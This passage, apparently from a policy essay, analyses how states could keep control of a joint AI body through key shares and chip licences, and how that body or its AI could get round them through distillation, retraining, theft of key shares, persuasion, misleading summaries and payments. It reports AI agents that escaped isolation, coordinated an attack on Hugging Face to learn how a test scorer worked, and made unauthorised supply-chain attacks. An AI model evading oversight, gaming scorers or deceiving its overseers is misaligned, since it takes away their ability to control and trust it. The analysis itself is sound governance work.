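All of these students were small, and size limits what a student can learn. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion weights could learn little from a much larger teacher, while one with 1.7 billion could learn from a teacher with 8 billion. A joint AI body could train a student as large as its teacher, so its copy would probably be better than the ones in these experiments.

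### Distillation by Chinese companies

Most of the evidence about larger student models comes from accusations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it says used them to improve its own models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The agencies believe distillation considerably shortens development and lowers its cost.

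*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by the American think tank SCSP in October 2026, gives Fable 5 a score of 163 on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities and Kimi K3 a score of 158. The leading American model scored about 142 in January 2025, so the American frontier had risen by at least a point a month. The five-point gap therefore represents at most about five months of progress.

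SCSP warns that the scores can't show how much of this closeness is due to distillation, because Chinese engineers have also made real advances. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the core question in the dispute. The accusers aren't neutral, since Anthropic competes with these companies and the American agencies want to protect the country's lead. The comparison suggests that capable engineers with access to a rival's outputs can come close to its model, but it doesn't show that the outputs would be enough without the engineers, their chips and the model they started from.

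A joint AI body would have all of these, and much easier access to the teacher. Anthropic says Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If the average exchange were 5,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 755 billion tokens. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a host with 6.25% of the hypothetical cluster could generate that much text in four and a half hours, or in under two days at a tenth of the calculated speed. Training a student of the same size on that text would take less than a thousandth of the compute used in the original run. The body may not need that much text, since Anthropic says it found "significant uplift" in its own research from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected.

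The student has to be fairly capable before it starts. The body could use an unfinished version of its own model, saved partway through training, if the states had not locked those versions too. It could also download a model whose developer has published the weights.

Filtering out dangerous subjects would not make the model's outputs safe to collect. Anthropic found that distilled models can help with biological and cyber threats even if the text they learned from contained little about either, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over to them. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI requires the AI not to be loyal to any single country or person, but a distilled copy might not inherit that restriction, and the body's leadership would be free to train it to follow a different rule about loyalty.

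### Can limits on outputs prevent this?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that this data is tokens of Claude's reasoning. The figures are Anthropic's own, and distillers have had little time to adapt. Even a 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, ten times the number that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company DeepSeek in February.

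According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the American agencies also recommend that providers limit the depth of the reasoning they show, vary the style of their answers, or switch suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them.

Defences against distillation work for a company that wants to protect its model from some of its customers. In a joint AI body, the states would be guarding against the body itself, which provides the model. It would have no reason to limit its own access, and it could collect the text it needed from ordinary work for honest users. The states would have to write the limits into the approved program that runs the model. A cap on output tight enough to prevent distillation might also rule out long research projects, which are a large part of what governments would want the model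 for.

Refusing access altogether is more reliable. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, two models it does not offer to the general public. States could get the same protection by locking a finished model before the body used it at all, but not after they had agreed to months of normal use.

### Retraining from the old data

If the states lock a model immediately, the body has no outputs to learn from, but it still has the data and code it used to train the model, and a record of which settings worked. The first version probably took many experiments and some failed runs, which the body would not have to repeat. With all of its chips, it could train an equivalent model in 100 days or less.

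Unlike Ukraine, which had no plant for making warheads, the body would still have the cluster that trained its first model. A divided key without any control over compute would therefore delay the body by about three months at most.

The states could also lock up the training data and records. That would slow the body down, but much of the data would be available elsewhere, and the engineers would remember most of what they had learned. Chips that blocked the training of new models would help more, but nobody has yet built guarantee processors that can reliably distinguish training from inference.

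### How quickly training gets cheaper

Closing most of the data centres slows retraining, but the delay shrinks over time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute required fell about threefold each year, based on language models released up to 2023. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the rate at about sixfold, with wide uncertainty. That month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

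Suppose the requirement falls by a factor of g each year and the body has a tenth of its former compute. After t years, a model at the old level takes 1/gᵗ of the original compute. The body can train one in the original time when gᵗ reaches 10, which happens after

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g years

For other shares, 10 is replaced by however many times more compute the body used to have.

| Compute the body still has | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
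|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

The training run adds 100 days, so if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, a body with a tenth of the compute originally required would have the new model after about 2.4 years. It could finish earlier by starting sooner and training for longer. If it started after one year, when the requirement had fallen to a third, the run would take 333 days and the body would finish after 1.9 years. At the 60-fold rate, starting early saves almost no time.

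The calculation assumes that the body benefits from new methods as fast as the whole field finds them, which may overstate its progress. The measured rates come from many companies and universities that ran enormous numbers of experiments and published some of the results. A body with a tenth of the field's compute could run fewer experiments, and if its members had banned frontier training everywhere else, it would have fewer published results to learn from. But it would also have very capable AI to do the research, which might push the rate above any in the historical record.

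It also assumes that each method works equally well at every scale, and that the body gets no better chips. The higher estimates may already include some of the gains from distillation, because a small model that learned from a large one seems to need little compute if the compute used to train the large one is left out. A body that had saved its model's outputs could use these gains, but counting them both under distillation and here would be a mistake.

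These estimates are uncertain, but if states shut off nine tenths of the compute, the body would plausibly need between ten months and two years to train another model like the first. It would need about half a year if they shut off half, as the eight partners of the US could under Intelsat for AGI.

### How far behind are open models?

Some developers reproduce a frontier model's abilities without its weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The open models' developers did not have the closed models' weights, training data or internal records, whereas a joint AI body locked out of its own model would lack only the weights.

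The comparison is imperfect because developers may tune their models to the tests that such estimates use. Closed companies may also have better models that they haven't released, which would make the real lag longer. The open developers had large clusters of their own and could use the closed models' outputs, as Anthropic complains, so the four-month lag is weak evidence of how a body that has lost most of its compute would fare. The gap also changes over time. By SCSP's approximate figures, the best Chinese models, many of them open, were 26 points behind the best American ones in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November.

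The body could also download an open model and use it within days. As long as outsiders keep publishing models four months behind the frontier, a divided key protects very little. If the states withheld their parts of the key, the body would lose four months of progress, and it could use its saved outputs to recover part of that.

MacAskill's plan would change this, since the member states would ban frontier training outside the project. If the ban held, the newest open model would date from about when the ban began, and after three years it would be far behind the project's own. The monopoly, which he wants for other reasons, would make the key more valuable, but it would also leave the states with no other project to turn to if they had to lock the body's model.

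### Finding other chips

The body needs far less compute if it already has a copy of the weights. The servers in Epoch AI's cluster cost roughly $3 million each, so the six needed to run a finished model would cost about $18 million, and the body could probably rent them for far less. Training a new model would take a tenth of the cluster, which would cost $15 billion.

The body could earn some of this money. If it ran the whole cluster at a tenth of the calculated speed, it would produce 75 million tokens a second. If it found buyers for all of them at $10 per million, it would take in about $24 billion a year before costs, enough to pay for a sixth of a new cluster. After losing nine tenths of its compute, it would earn only $2.4 billion a year, so a body that intended to defect would do better to save or invest the money first.

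Money that has to pass through banks is easy to stop, as Autistici/Inventati found. The states could freeze the body's accounts and forbid chipmakers and cloud companies to deal with it. But they would have to act before the body placed its orders, and they might not recognise purchases it made through other companies.

Large purchases are hard to hide. Aarne and Petrie want their register of chips to cover factories and data centres too, with national intelligence agencies looking for violations. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise calls for governments to track shipments and inventories. It also predicts that rival states will sabotage any attempt at AI dominance, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and argues that the threat alone could deter such attempts. Members of a joint body might use cyberattacks against a secret cluster, but they would be more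 reluctant to bomb one on another member's soil.

Aarne and Petrie concede that small amounts of unregistered compute would probably remain available. They don't expect this to matter much, because they aim to govern the most powerful models, which take large clusters to train. That reasoning is sound for a terrorist group with no model of its own, but a joint AI body that had copied its weights wouldn't need to train a model, and running the copy would take only about a megawatt of power.

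Better training methods will also make large runs less visible. If the methods improve sixfold each year, a run as long as Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt one could achieve the same results with one gigawatt after 1.3 years and 100 megawatts after 2.6 years. A 100-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre, so the states would then have to rely on counting chips.

The founders' strongest hold over the body is probably the supply of new chips. If they cut it off, the body could not replace the chip industry within a few years, however much it knew about AI. Anthropic, which supports American export controls on chips, argues that the controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training, because collecting and using the data at scale also takes advanced chips. Cutting off the supply would require Taiwan's cooperation, however, and would not affect chips the body already owns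 unless they need operating licences.

### How long each hold lasts

The table gives rough times for a body whose original model took 100 days to train. It leaves out any time the body gains by preparing in advance.

| What the states withhold | What the body still has | Quickest substitute | Time until the body has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key, before anyone has used the model | All its chips, data and know-how | Retraining | 100 days or less |
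| The key, after months of use | The same, plus saved outputs | A student trained on the outputs | Days or weeks for a partial copy, given a capable model to start from |
| Nine tenths of the chips | The model, running on the other tenth | None needed to use the model; cheaper training to make another like it | 0.6 to 2.1 years, plus the training run |
| Licences for every chip | A copy of the weights | A few unlicensed servers | As long as it takes to buy or rent them |
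| Licences for every chip, and the key | Money, data and know-how | A new cluster | Probably years, if the states also control the supply of chips |

Member states have more control over the body if they withhold both the key to the weights and the chip licences. A body with licensed chips but no weights can train a new model, and one with weights but no licensed chips can run them on a handful of unlicensed ones. A body with neither has to build a large cluster before it can train a new model. This is the only case in which the delay clearly exceeds the time governments need to notice and respond.

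The body would only regain capabilities that the states had reached earlier, which may reassure them. As long as the states keep nine tenths of the compute and both sides improve their methods at the same rate, the body stays 0.6 to 2.1 years behind. The states could use that lead to defend their networks and look for hidden data centres.

But the founders would have the lead only if they used the compute. The machines would be in several countries, most of the people who knew how to run them would have worked for the body, and under MacAskill's plan there would be no other frontier project that could take over. To be ready, founders would have to train their own engineers before any dispute and let them practise on the body's models. Each engineer would need access to the weights, which would give a thief more people to approach.

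An older level of capability may also be enough for the body's purposes. If its first model could already plan a coup or break into government networks, an equivalent model a year later could probably do much the same, unless the states had improved their defences in the meantime. The substitutes matter less if the states withhold consent earlier, while they could still tolerate the best model the body could rebuild.

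## Could the body break into or win over the key-holders?

If the body couldn't replace what the states withhold, it might try to steal the key shares or persuade the founders to hand them over. Intelsat for AGI sets the threshold at six of the nine shares. The body's chances of getting six depend on how well each state guards its share and on whether several states are likely to fail for the same reason.

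Suppose the body has the same chance p of obtaining each share, and success in one state makes no difference to the others. Its chance of getting at least six of the nine is

84p⁶(1 − p)³ + 36p⁷(1 − p)² + 9p⁸(1 − p) + p⁹

where 84, 36 and 9 are the numbers of ways to pick six, seven and eight states out of nine.

| Chance of obtaining any one share | Chance of obtaining six or more |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00006, or about 1 in 16,000 |
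| 0.3 | 0.025, or about 1 in 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25, or about 1 in 4 |

The threshold magnifies the effect of changes in p. When p rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the body is three times as likely to get any one share but almost 400 times as likely to get six. If AI gave the body even a moderate advantage over every state's defences, the threshold would lose most of its value.

The calculation also assumes that the states fail independently. If all nine used the same software, and it had a 1% chance of containing a flaw that exposed every share, the body's overall chance of success would be just over 1%. That is more than 150 times the first figure in the table, and adding more founders would not reduce it.

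Partial sharing is also dangerous. The US and the four other founders that already share sensitive information with it might protect their key shares with a common system. If that system failed, the body would have five shares at once and need only one from the other four founders. With a 10% chance of failure for the common system and for each of the other four states, the body's chance of success is

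0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁴) = 0.034

or about 1 in 29, instead of 1 in 16,000.

### Two thefts that met the threshold

Cryptocurrency firms often require several signatures to move money, and thieves have twice obtained enough of them to steal very large sums. Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity, required signatures from five of nine computers. In March 2022 a thief got control of four belonging to Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, and a fifth belonging to a linked organisation, according to Fortune (2022). Sky Mavis had received access to the fifth computer a few months earlier, and nobody had fully revoked it, as ITPro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency* explains. ForkLog traces the breach to a fraudulent message that deceived one Sky Mavis employee.

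The thief took cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million. Ronin's *Community Alert* states that Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw funds. A body that copied key shares would leave the originals in place, so the states might take much longer to notice. Sky Mavis responded by requiring eight signatures out of nine. A joint AI body's founders could do the same, but two of them could then block any use of the keys.

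In February 2025 thieves took $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, with valid signatures from three of its six signers, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). They tampered with the software that showed the signers what they were approving, so they did not need to steal the signers' keys. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that this software came from an outside supplier and that the thieves got in by deceiving one of its developers. Bybit kept the money in an offline wallet, but the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on their own devices, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

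In both cases, deceiving one person was enough to start a theft that a threshold should have prevented. An official who releases a key share also relies on a display to see what he is approving. If the joint AI body supplied that display to all nine founders, it could mislead them all in the same way.

### Break-ins by AI

AI systems became much better at attacking computers during 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

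By May, a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated network, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of security tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

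The simulated networks were small and nobody was defending them. AISI gave the models initial access and did not penalise them for setting off alarms. The results are therefore weak evidence about a key share that guards keep offline, where getting in is the hard part. They are more relevant to the office networks of the ministries and contractors that look after the shares.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which the company had not assigned to any earlier model. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In tests led by human experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

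The security company Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, gives a more qualified account in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Astra scored 52% at evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A body would need to evade detection to collect six shares before the states noticed and replaced the ones it had already taken.

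Neither company reports a test against an offline key or the people who guard one. But Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and if several states used the same software to protect their shares, they could all have the same flaw.

Getting six shares from six countries would also take coordination, and AI agents have coordinated without anyone planning it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

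METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that one agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The incident is good evidence that many agents can organise themselves for a difficult attack, but they attacked an online service and did not have to get past guards or persuade an official to hand over a secret.

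AISI has since reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through one of its suppliers, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nine states would have many suppliers between them, and some suppliers would probably serve more than one. AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

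### Can AI out-argue people?

The body could also try to persuade the key-holders to hand over their shares. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was an AI or a person. The researchers compared the change in opinion with the effect of a chat about a non-political subject.

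The human persuaders had strong incentives, since the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten policy positions and had paid time to prepare.

| Human persuaders | How many | Their effect on opinion, in percentage points | AI's lead over them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
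| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it lost its whole lead over the coached group. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

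In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

The effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

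Hackenburg and colleagues tested paid volunteers in conversations of about 14 minutes, with little at stake. An official responsible for a key share would have legal duties, government instructions and colleagues who could object. Moving a few points on a policy scale is also far from giving up a state secret. But officials might talk to the body's AI every week for years, and nobody has tested whether the effect builds up over repeated conversations. The fading of the effect might not help the states much either, because if an official releases a share while persuaded and the body copies the weights, changing his mind later makes no difference.

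### Advice, security and payments

The body may not have to target officials if they already rely on its AI. Suppose the body asks nine states to release their key shares after a restart. Each state has to check whether the request is routine, which could mean reading thousands of pages of records, and the body's AI would be the most capable tool for summarising them. A summary could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the one entry that should have worried the reader. If all nine states used the same AI, they would probably all miss it.

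METR's investigators faced a similar difficulty. They had about 1,300 extremely long records of agents' actions to examine, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of free credits for AI services, and OpenAI gave them unusually generous usage limits. They took no payment from OpenAI and stand by their conclusions, but the arrangement suggests that the inspectors of a joint AI body could easily come to depend on the body for the tools to inspect it.

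States might also want the body's AI to help secure their keys. AISI used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, and every model found something worth fixing. A state would want the best model available for this work, but if that model belonged to the body, the state would have to show it the defences around its key share. A disloyal model could report most of the flaws it found and leave one out. Even an honest model would reveal weaknesses to the body's staff, who could exploit them until the state fixed them. Refusing the help would also be risky, because criminals and hostile governments will have capable AI too.

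The body could win founders over without deceiving them. It could offer a founder a new data centre, early access to its next model or a larger share of its income, none of which would necessarily be illegal. Because it needs only six of the nine founders, it can ignore the three that demand the most.

Small payments might be enough even if every founder would rather keep the body dependent. Suppose each state values keeping control at 100, and the body offers each 5 for its share. A state that expects at least six others to sell will lose control whatever it does, so it is better off taking the money. It has reason to refuse only if it expects exactly five others to sell, because its own share then decides the outcome. If all nine expect the others to sell, they accept a total of 45 for control they value at 900. The body could encourage this by telling each founder, truthfully or not, that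 the others have already agreed.

Requiring all nine shares would remove the problem, since every state's share would be needed, but any state could then withhold its share to extract concessions from the others.

If the states' computers sign operating licences automatically, the body only has to keep officials in six states from switching off the signatures. Persuading a busy official to wait for more evidence is probably easier than persuading one to hand over a secret.

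### Protecting the key-holders

A state can protect its share from remote intrusion by keeping it on a device that never connects to a network. For keys that authorise chips, Petrie recommends certified hardware security modules and strict control over who can enter the room. But the states have to use their shares at some point, and Bybit's offline wallet did not protect signers who couldn't trust what their screens showed.

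Offline keys are also impractical for licences that need renewing every few days. The states could copy the internet's root key system, in which an offline key periodically approves working keys for everyday use. If the body stole enough working keys, it could issue licences only until those keys expired.

Using different hardware and software in each state would make failures more independent. But each of the nine systems would get less expert attention than a single common one, and small states might struggle to build a good system. If separate systems raised p from 0.1 to 0.3, the body's chance of getting six shares would be 2.5%. A common system would be safer if experts from all nine countries could reduce its chance of failure below 2.5%.

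Systems that look different can also have the same weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Nine programs written by separate teams would share such a weakness if they all followed the same standard. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries that distrust each other design components together and justify every choice, which would make a hidden flaw harder to introduce. For physical protection, rival blocs could each build an enclosure and put one inside the other. This works best with two blocs and would be cumbersome if nine states each wanted a layer.

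Signing in person makes it harder to impersonate an official or alter a request on its way to him. If officials met in one room, each with a device from a different supplier, they could also compare what their screens showed before approving anything. This would be reasonable for unlocking a new model a few times a year, but too slow for routine restarts. It also would not help if the body had persuaded an official before he travelled.

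Domestic rules could keep any one official from giving away a state's share. A state could divide its share among five offices, such as two ministries, a parliamentary committee, a court and an auditor, and require three of them to agree. If each office had an independent 10% chance of failing, the state's risk would fall from 10% to just under 1%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because offices of the same government often use the same suppliers and read the same briefings. States could also ban officials from taking gifts from the body or working for it later. Such rules may stop a corrupt official, but a government that has decided to sell its consent can change them. It would help if the founders agreed to publish all dealings with the body, because each state could then check whether the others had really agreed to sell.

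The results on persuasion suggest that states could also require the body to argue its case in short submissions, with enough time for people to check each claim. In the experiments, limits on length and speed cut AI's effect by 4.2 points, but the AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater. Short submissions would also leave out details that officials might need to judge a difficult request.

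To check those details and find flaws in their own systems, the states would need AI that the body does not control. They could use models with published weights. AISI found that the best of these performed security tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the body's AI could handle tasks about two to three times as long as the states' AI could. AISI cautions that its finding may not hold for the recent jumps in ability. Using several models would help somewhat, because AISI found that different models had different strengths.

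MacAskill's ban on frontier training outside the project would make this gap much larger. If the states' models stopped improving when the ban began and the body's kept improving on trend, after two years the body's AI could handle tasks about 34 times as long as theirs could. The states could exempt a defensive model of their own from the ban, but they would have to train and guard it separately from the body, which would be very expensive. They would also need to choose its developer carefully, since MacAskill expects the leading AI companies to work for the project as contractors. In the Hugging Face incident, agents based on two different OpenAI models worked together, so a second model from the same company might not be an independent check on the first.
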